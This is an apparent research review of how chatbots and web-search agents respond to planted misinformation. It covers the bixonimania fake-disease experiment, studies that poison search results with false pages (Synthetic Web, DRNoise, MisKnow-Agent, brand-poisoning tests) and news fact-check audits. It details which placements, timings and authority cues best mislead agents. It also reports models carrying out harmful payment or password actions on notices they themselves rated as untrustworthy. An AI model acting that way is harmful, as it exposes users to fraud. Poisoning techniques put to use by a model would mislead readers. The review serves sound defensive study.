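The dates suggest that Copilot and Gemini found the disease through web search rather than learning about it in training. Companies usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, but both chatbots described the disease within weeks of the first blog post. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so any answer they gave in April either came within four days of it or relied on the blog posts alone. Perplexity is built around web search, and its prevalence figure matches the preprint.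 Later models may also have learned the claim in training, a separate problem that has its own experiments. Asking the same questions with search switched off would distinguish claims found through search from those learned in training.

The answers had become inconsistent by March 2026. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but said a few days later that the disease was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Google told *Nature* that the Gemini answers came from an earlier model.

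Several chatbots have corrected their answers about bixonimania since the experiment became public, but this is weak evidence that they can spot an invented disease. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, and a search for it returns news reports about the hoax, so a model can give the right answer by repeating these sources. A new test would need a different invented disease.

### What the experiment could not measure

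Osmanovic Thunström's experiment had no control, because it did not compare bixonimania with a real disease that was equally rare and had equally little written about it. A chatbot that accepted both, or rejected both as obscure, would not be distinguishing the invented disease from the real one. The published answers are a handful of examples, without a count of how many questions the team asked or how many answers expressed doubt. They show that chatbots can accept an invented disease as real, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

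There is also no comparison with an invented name that nobody had planted anywhere. Copilot's remark about an intriguing and relatively rare condition contains nothing specific from the blog posts or preprints, and a model might say the same about any medical-sounding word a user asked about. Perplexity's figure is better evidence that the planted text reached the answers, as are the cases in which a chatbot supplied the name when given only symptoms.

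### Invented details in patient cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues, led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested how models respond to invented terms that no document supports. Their 2025 article in *Communications Medicine* describes 300 patient cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, disease, or sign that a doctor might see in an examination or on a scan. Physicians checked the cases before the researchers gave them to six language models. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail, for example by explaining what the result of a non-existent blood test meant.

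Each of the six models failed in 50% to 82% of its answers, and GPT-4o did best. A prompt designed to make the models more careful about unsupported information lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the output less random, did not help significantly, so randomness was not the main cause of the errors.

A model can therefore treat an invented term as real just because a user mentions it, even without a fake preprint. This depends partly on how the model interprets its task. A doctor who describes a patient doesn't normally expect an argument about whether the tests exist, and a model may accept the details as given and answer the question. The effect of the warning supports this explanation, because a prompt can't teach a model any medicine and can only change how it uses its existing knowledge. The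 instruction to use its own knowledge had much the same effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests with false names.

The warning may also have made the models doubt real but obscure blood tests. The experiment could not detect this because every case contained an invented detail.

### Hospital notes and social media posts

In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It covers false medical claims and advice, not just invented terms. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the researchers gave a total of 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, some with special medical training. Mount Sinai's own announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the smaller figures of nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

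According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the false claims came in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation, conversations from social media and public forums, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. Each prompt appeared once in neutral wording and ten more times with a logical fallacy attached, such as circular reasoning. If every model received every version once, the 3.4 million prompts correspond to about 15,000 different texts.

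Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. With neutral wording, they accepted the false claim about 32% of the time overall, close to 47% of the time in discharge notes, and about 9% of the time in social media posts. OpenAI's GPT models were among the least likely to accept false claims, while the weakest model accepted more than 60% of them.

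The claims differed as well as the format, so the gap may not be due to format alone. Health myths that circulate on social media have often drawn public corrections, which a model may have read in training. There are no such corrections for a false recommendation that a researcher has just written into a hospital note, and the true statements around it about the same patient may make it look more credible. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to test the same claim in both a note and a post.

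Some of this trust is reasonable. Discharge notes are usually right, so a claim in one deserves a higher prior than the same claim in a forum. But anyone can imitate the format. Osmanovic Thunström used an abstract, a reference list and a university address to make her invented pages look like honest ones. A checker should therefore establish where a document came from before trusting it more for its format. For example, it should check that an apparent hospital note comes from the hospital's own records and not from a web page that only looks like one.

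Most of the added fallacies made the models less likely to accept a false claim, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study. This may be because a bad argument draws attention to a claim that would otherwise go unnoticed. Two fallacies made acceptance more likely: the appeal to authority, in which someone with standing endorses the claim, and the slippery slope, which warns that one step will lead to disaster. Larger models generally did better.

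All 3.4 million prompts contained misinformation, so this study does not provide a false-alarm rate either. The models might also reject sound advice that a patient found on a forum.

### Noticing that a name is unfamiliar

Unlike a false dose in ClashEval, which could conflict with the dose the model had learned, an invented name has no learned value to contradict. To flag such a name as doubtful, a model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar and judge that it would probably be familiar if it referred to something real.

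Models do have some internal signal of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Google's Gemma models about films, songs, cities and athletes, and found directions in the models' activations that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened the "unfamiliar" direction, a model declined questions about things it knew. Strengthening the "familiar" direction made it invent facts about things it didn't know. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer was the default and a familiar name switched it off.

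These experiments tested names alone. A retrieved page also describes the disease's symptoms, cause and prevalence, and bixonimania's description uses ordinary medical vocabulary. The experiments don't show whether the signal survives that much familiar context. As a precaution, a designer could ask the model whether it knows the disease before showing it any retrieved pages.

The second step, judging whether the model should recognise the name, depends on the subject. Suppose 20 of 1,000 disease names in retrieved pages are invented, and the model fails to recognise 19 of those and 49 of the 980 real ones. An unfamiliar name then has about a 28% chance of being invented, which is a good reason to search further.

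If the names instead belong to small companies, and the model has never heard of 80% of the real ones, the same 19 inventions are mixed with 784 real but unfamiliar names. An unfamiliar name then has only a 2.4% chance of being invented. All of these numbers are illustrative, but unfamiliarity is useful evidence only in subjects the model knows thoroughly.

In 2025, the marketing-software company Ahrefs invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, spread conflicting stories about it online, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that almost all of the platforms used the third-party stories, even though Xarumei's official FAQ denied them. But Ahrefs had invented the FAQ too, so the platforms had no true account to draw on. A model relying only on background knowledge could have said only that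 it had no information about Xarumei, which is also true of many real firms.

Medicine suits the plausibility check better, and invented names make answers easier to mark. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that does not exist. Any substantive elaboration on those 45 must be wrong. Mixing invented and genuine names can also reveal whether a model wrongly labels real treatments as invented. Allaf and Ozcan add that errors differ in their consequences, since a clinician who acts on a made-up treatment protocol may do more harm than one who reads a made-up citation.

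By this reasoning, bixonimania should have looked suspicious. Language models can describe even progeria, a disease of premature ageing that affects about one newborn in several million. A condition with some 89,000 patients worldwide, caused by ordinary screens and cured in most cases by two weeks of tinted glasses, would normally have been mentioned often in medical writing before 2024. But the second preprint calls bixonimania "recently identified", a description also used for genuine discoveries. This makes the objection much weaker, because a model would be unlikely to have information about a disease that doctors had only just discovered.

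## Research agents given one false document

The chatbots that described bixonimania had only invented sources about the disease. A research agent usually has more sources available. It is a language model that runs its own searches, decides which pages to open, and writes an answer or a report when it judges that it has read enough. If one page is false and several others are true, the agent can discover the conflict by reading further. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents do this. They added a believable false page to a collection that also contained the truth.

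### Worlds that no model remembers

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 invent four small webs, each with its own organisations, laws and events. Together the webs contain 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and 43% of the sites are unreliable by design. The researchers then asked GPT-5 each candidate question four times without search and removed those it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

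Background knowledge is much less helpful here than in ClashEval, because no model was trained on information about an invented law. An agent has to rely mainly on internal consistency and corroboration.

Each search returned ten results with titles and short extracts. The agent could open any article in full and had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results and left every true article available. The prompt included instructions to be sceptical and to compare several sources where possible.

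Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Correct, no false article added | Correct, one false article placed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows don't show the effect of false articles, because those models failed almost every question anyway. Oddly, o4-mini did much worse than the older GPT-4o. A technical fault may be the cause, although more than 99% of the answers had the required format.

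GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so the conflict led to almost no extra research. The models also remained highly confident in their answers even as their accuracy fell sharply.

One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the true figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an unpublished review that appears nowhere else, and describes the true figure as left over from an early draft. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

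By Bayes' rule, the evidence strongly favored the true figure. Suppose the sources are so poor that an article is only three times as likely to give a figure when the figure is right as when it is wrong. If both figures start out equally likely, four independent articles for the true figure and one for the false one give odds of 3⁴/3, or 27 to one, that the true figure is right, a probability of about 96%. The story about the draft weakens this a little, because it would explain why other articles repeat an outdated number. But one of the true articles quotes the Treasury's guidance on enforcing the law, and officials are very unlikely to have based that guidance on a discarded draft.

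The false article is also headed "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know About DPALD" (DPALD is the law's abbreviation), which is the style of a conspiracy site. General knowledge of how unreliable pages sound could therefore still have helped, even though knowledge of the subject could not.

People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four worlds. There is also a small inconsistency under the GRIM test, since 46 correct answers out of 50 make 92% and 47 make 94%, so 93% is possible only if some questions had more than one answer. The participants saw each question both with and without the article and may have remembered some answers. These problems don't come close to explaining the 75-point gap between people and GPT-5. However, about 33 points of that gap existed without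 the false article, so part of it reflects ordinary research skill.

### A ready answer against scattered records

In Synthetic Web, several true articles state the right figure outright. *DRNoise* (2026) makes the right answer harder to find than the false one. Each of its 100 tasks comes with two sets of business records. An agent can work out the answer from either set, but no single record states it. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to match supplier codes to names, look up when certificates expire, and compare arrival times with schedules. The answer is Brindle Components. The second version of the task adds a short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication.

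| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved without the false page. Qwen3-32B had solved so few that its smaller drop is not evidence that it resisted the false page. The effect also appeared in a different agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

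The researchers examined a single run of GPT-5.4 more closely. The model solved 81 tasks without the false page and 12 with it. It retrieved at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but with the false page, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it collected a complete set of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. It seems to have stopped early because it had found a sentence that answered the question. Without the false page, it solved 81 tasks with only 45 complete sets, so it did not always need a complete set, and these counts alone are not enough to determine how many errors came from stopping too soon.

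*DRNoise* includes a simple mathematical model of why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose that refuting the false page takes m steps, that the agent stops with probability s before each search, and that each search completes a step with probability p. With no limit on searches, the chance of reaching the refutation before stopping is

[(1 − s)p ÷ (s + (1 − s)p)]ᵐ

Suppose an agent must complete three steps, and in each round it has a 20% chance of stopping and, if it continues, a 50% chance of completing a step. It then advances in 40% of rounds, so it completes any one step two times in three and all three about 30% of the time. If the chance of stopping falls to 5%, it completes all three 74% of the time. These values are illustrative, and the researchers did not estimate the real ones. Still, the model fits the finding in Synthetic Web that agents used only a handful of the 100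 rounds available.

In one test, GPT-5.4 received all the records at once instead of searching for them. It solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. In the search version, it had switched to the false answer on 68 tasks. Even if all nine errors were among those 68, the model could resolve the conflict between the false page and the other records in at least 59 of them.

A general instruction to verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Two more specific prompts raised it to 67 and 64. Both included a warning that a summary might state an answer directly and an instruction to follow the underlying records if they conflicted with the summary. This nearly describes the trap, and a user would seldom know to give such a warning. The tests also included no accurate summaries, so the prompts' false-alarm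 rate is unknown.

Stopping early does not explain every failure. In one run, the agent searched nine times, compared with five in the version without the false page. It twice retrieved a record showing that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment due at 11:30 late, at 12:06. It then named Rook Machining as the supplier that had delivered everything on time.

### False conclusions in long reports

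Commercial "deep research" products write reports that may draw on dozens of searches. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents of this kind, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. For each of 100 research tasks, their system, MisKnow-Agent, wrote documents supporting one false conclusion. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or disputed it.

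Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusions. With one false document available, 54.7% of reports did. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three and was no higher with four or five, so the first document accounted for most of the increase.

One false conclusion concerns a supposed 2024 release of Gaussian, a program that chemists use to simulate molecules. The documents describe a new setting that solves a difficult modelling problem and that 92% of research groups in the field have already adopted. A model can check this claim for plausibility, unlike the invented laws in Synthetic Web. A setting that common should already be familiar to a model that knows the field, so its unfamiliarity is a reason to doubt the claim, as with bixonimania.

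The next table shows how often reports adopted the false conclusion as the researchers varied one factor at a time. Each rate is an average over the six combinations of agent and model.

| What varied | Share of reports misled |
| --- | --- |
| Authority of the supposed source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
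| Stage at which the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

The point at which the agent received the false document made by far the largest difference. WebThinker was misled in 27.7% of reports when the document came before its research and in 87.7% when it came just before writing. Research done after the document arrives may contradict it or crowd it out, and an agent that receives it just before writing does no further research. WebThinker's lower rate with early documents therefore owed little to any ability to recognise them as false.

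The false document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Shah and Ozgur had suggested that agents treat the top position as a sign of reliability, but they tested only that position. Both may be right, since an agent that has to choose which results to open could well favour the first, while one that reads the whole list would have less reason to.

In some tasks, agents avoided the false conclusion only because they never retrieved a false document. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved one in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. With Qwen3.5, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those, for an overall rate of 50%. The overall rates are almost the same, even though WebThinker was better at judging what it read when it used Qwen3.5.

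Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents through its interface for local sources and left its normal search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three. The source's apparent authority affected Gemini far more than the open-source agents. Its adoption rate was 54% for high-authority documents and 8% for low-authority ones.

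### Tone and hedging

If agents judge a page partly by how it sounds, they may be influenced by cues that have little to do with truth. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 a mixture of genuine and false passages and asked for verdicts on claims from a fact-checking collection. The models gave wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time when the false passages had the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% when they were formal and full of citations, and 36.9% when they were informal rumours.

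This only partly agrees with the results for long reports, where a false document misled agents more when it was written like a research paper than like a news story. The tasks differ, and a scientific paper is a more natural source for a research report than for a check on a public claim. Informal writing was the least persuasive across the studies. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 54% of the tasks when that answer came from an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% for the trade review and 83% for an official audit report.

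Zhan and colleagues also compared hedged wording, such as "results suggest", with confident wording, such as "results prove", in otherwise identical claims. The models rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were hedged and 6.8% when they were confident. Hedging made little difference on false claims, which the models got wrong 43.1% of the time when hedged and 45.7% when confident. Careful researchers hedge, so a check that penalises hedging will tend to reject honest work.

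However, the doubling rests on very few answers. The percentages for individual models imply about 15 claims of each kind per model, and the totals are consistent with 10 rejections out of 69 hedged true claims and 5 out of 73 confident ones. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 made eight of the ten rejections of hedged claims. The result is a reason to test newer models for this bias, but weak evidence of how large it is.

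### Failing to look and failing to act

The models may fail in these cases because they cannot tell that the page is false, or because they could tell but never check.

Results from MisKnow-Agent suggest that a model can recognise a document as false when that is the only question, yet rely on it when it is one of many sources for a report. Zhu and colleagues used a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. Three of those five models then ran the research agents, which adopted the documents' false conclusions in more than half of their reports.

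This unanimous verdict can't be read as a 100% detection rate, because the researchers revised any document that a verifier accepted as real and discarded it if the revisions kept failing. They kept 5,933 of the 6,000 possible documents (100 tasks, three levels of authority, four styles and five institutions), but they do not report how many of those needed revision. The published test also contains no genuine documents, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Asking a model whether a page is misleading is also a strong hint that it is.

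In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that agents do not check. They added documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. The documents contained no falsehoods, so an agent that used one had failed to check whether it answered the question.

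If agents commit to claims too early, making them check first should help. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent check a claim before basing further research on it. With this system, a GPT-4o agent waited for independent support before relying on planted claims an average of 29.5 percentage points more often.

An agent may judge a document implausible and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools. When they had rated a notice 3 or lower, the models still carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

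Models acted on notices they distrusted partly out of obedience to the user. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the rate of harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. The rate also depended on the type of risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every suspicious request for money or passwords but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it had given them an average credibility of only 1.7. Writing a research report is a different task, but a model could also go along with a false claim it distrusts there if the user's question presupposes the claim.

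Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average when the models were not asked for the rating. A designer could therefore have an agent rate each source before using it. This would add little work, but four of the five models would still have taken most of the harmful actions.

Inability to resolve the conflict probably doesn't explain most of the failures in *DRNoise*, because GPT-5.4 resolved it in 91 of 100 tasks once it had all the records. Synthetic Web has no comparable test, so the cause of the failures there is less clear. GPT-5 sometimes read the true articles and still chose the false figure, and it once made 162 tool calls on a timeline without getting the events in order. Some of those failures probably happened because the model had difficulty combining many sources.

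Adding checks to long research tasks has had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow at the start to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until it found reliable support. This reduced the share of misled reports from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead reduced it to 20–58%. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both methods left 62% of reports misled, slightly more than either method alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

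### Newer models and invented brands

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online, after which several chatbots recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and tests ten agents on similar inventions. The models include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than those in the other studies but not the leading models of December 2026. The test collection mixes about 72,000 genuine pages with about five false pages, rather than one, for each invented brand.

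The false pages came in three versions. The first asserted that the brand was good, the second included the claim in an ordinary guide or review, and the third added apparent support such as ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often an agent that had seen the false pages recommended the brand, with the standard prompt and with a cautionary one.

| Model | Bare claim | Bare claim, cautious prompt | Apparent support | Apparent support, cautious prompt |
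| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 17% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 33% | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% | 11% | 36% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 34% | 61% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36% | 19% | 44% | 38% |

The percentages are consistent with about 60 runs each, so differences of a few points mean little. The percentages also include lukewarm endorsements, such as calling a product "worth considering". With the cautious prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.92 out of 2 for recognising unreliable evidence, yet it recommended the brand in 17% to 33% of runs. Some of those answers may have expressed doubts about a product and listed it anyway.

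The newer agents rarely checked either. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that was not one of the false ones. Agents did this in about 2% of runs with the standard prompt and about 17% with the cautious prompt. This definition may be too strict for an invented brand. Only false pages describe such a brand, so an agent that searched, found nothing and treated the brand as suspect would not count as having checked.

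With the cautious prompt, the agents checked equally often whichever version of the false pages they saw. But across all ten models, the share of runs that ended in a recommendation rose from 28.6% with the bare claim to 38.6% with the version that had apparent support. Since the more convincing pages did not reduce checking, they probably worked by leading the agents to count the invented ratings and certificates as corroboration. One source invented all of these, just as one marketing vendor produced the 13 posts for $14.

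The researchers tested two models with reasoning on and off, and both recommended invented brands less often with it on. With the standard prompt, Kimi-K3 recommended them in 38.1% of runs with reasoning and 47.8% without it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 34.2% and 50.3%.

Background knowledge still helps when a model has it. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested 12 models and found that a single false page at the top of the search results could lead them to recommend a fake product, most easily in categories where they had no stable knowledge of the real products. Some models also invented further signs of the fake product's popularity.

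The side effects of making models more cautious vary widely. In tests by Bi and colleagues, the cautious prompt made all ten models' answers slightly less useful when false pages were present, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but had no consistent effect on a clean collection. It also increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter. The usefulness score is broad and does not count how many genuine brands an agent wrongly rejected. Of the four defences in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, two suppressed most recommendations of real products and one made the models more likely to recommend fake ones.

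Kanaan and colleagues found that warning Gemini 3.6 Flash about misleading notices reduced its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about four harmful actions and stop about 400 legitimate ones. The trade-off was much milder for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, whose harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% and correct actions from 99% to 92%.

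## False and true news put to chatbots with web search

Anyone who asks a chatbot about today's news needs it to reject false stories and accept true ones, even true ones that sound strange. Both kinds are newer than the model's training data. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on false news, and few of those tests include true stories for comparison.

### State propaganda and six chatbots

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, they chose 15 false narratives that had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

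On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it contradicted the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment did not count. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

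NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, using a more lenient standard. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the claim at all. The chatbots failed least often, followed by the search engines and then the AI summaries that appear above search results, though the summaries still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries did best, DuckDuckGo's came second and Microsoft Bing's did worst. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on very few answers.

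NPR did not test why the summaries did worse than the chatbots. It links the quality of all these tools to how much factual information is online. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Microsoft said its answers were based on search results, so a summary may repeat poor results where a chatbot would search again. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

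Chatbots may score high here without judging plausibility. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. General knowledge gives some reason to doubt it, since countries seldom bomb their own heritage sites. But Gemini also wrote that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign to deflect blame, a detail that a published debunking would include. NewsGuard's researchers had already written a fact-check of every narrative in the test.

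ChatGPT's answer about a Taiwanese petition came closer to an independent judgment. When asked how many people had called for the president's resignation, it answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This approach checks whether the numbers are corroborated, and it would work even if nobody had debunked the petition.

All 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that rejected every question would have scored 100%.

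### Before and after a fact-check

From February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact asked three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check, then asked again afterwards. Comparing the answers can help show whether a model judged the claim itself or found a debunking. The reporters used the models through developer APIs.

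Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots, 33 before it published the relevant fact-check and six after. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, then corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about fake images of Earth said to be from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still called one of the images real.

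These corrections suggest that the models depended heavily on published debunkings. However, Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Of the 33 earlier errors it lists, 27 concern pictures or video. Knowing what is plausible helps little in deciding which of two burning buildings a clip shows. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files.

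Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel few people use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then the models could have found Full Fact's articles. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the day a claim first spread.

In two errors on the list, chatbots instead rejected something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact-check. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York. He had taken office in January 2026, so old training data would explain the denial.

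### Why the older audits do not show a trend

NewsGuard has audited chatbots since 2024. In its first audit, ten chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). This audit and NPR's test differ too much to show how much chatbots have improved.

The 2024 audit covered 19 narratives with three prompts each, according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. One of the three came from a "malign actor" who openly wanted help producing disinformation. A chatbot might comply with such a request even if it could identify the story as false. NPR used no such prompt. The 2024 audit also counted both refusals and debunkings as "No Misinformation", whereas NPR required an accurate debunking.

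Counting refusals as failures can reverse the trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But NewsGuard acknowledged that if refusals also count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. The shares in the table are derived from these figures and from NewsGuard's June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025).

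| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

By August 2025, the chatbots were both debunking and repeating more false claims. They had stopped declining to answer and had added web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that they had become more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news. The claims also change from audit to audit, so some of the difference may come from harder claims.

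*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported failure rates on pro-China claims of 53% for seven Chinese chatbots and 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots' rate was higher mainly because they often declined to answer. NewsGuard sells AI companies a service that supplies debunkings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though its counts may still be accurate.

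### Claims that nobody has debunked

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1 when the model received summaries of PolitiFact's articles and 0.27 without them, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. A summary of the fact-check practically contains the verdict, so the higher score mostly measures reading comprehension. The study did not test breaking news.

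Models can still judge some new claims from their training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks from late 2025 and found that many signs of prior knowledge came from new claims about old facts, such as historical events or established policies.

Inventing false details about today's news is a better way to produce claims that nobody has debunked. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories. They slightly altered facts in the questions, as a user who misremembered a report might. Models that answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

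The model that was best at noticing false premises noticed 80% of them. Another noticed only 59% but gave more correct answers because it was better at finding the right source. As in ClashEval, rejecting a false claim and knowing the true one are partly separate skills. Correct reports of each event were online, so a model could catch the alteration by comparing accounts rather than relying on plausibility.

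*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often plausibility could help. The researchers wanted a model to judge false claims it had no specific knowledge of, so they asked it about 20 events and kept the eight it reported knowing nothing reliable about. The model then judged 800 AI-written false claims about those events and had to name its basis for each verdict.

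In a sample of 240 of these claims, the model gave general knowledge as its basis for 122 and resemblance to a known conspiracy theory for 9. It reported no reliable basis for 108, or 45%. That share was only 17% for claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, which had attracted conspiracy theories for years, but 55% to 63% for claims about the Paris Olympics, a bridge collapse in Baltimore and two other subjects. Checking plausibility therefore seems to help most when a false claim resembles earlier ones.

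These are the model's own reports, which can be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' self-reported knowledge with their accuracy on dated facts. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but its self-reported knowledge extended to early 2023. For GPT-4o, the gap was only one quarter.

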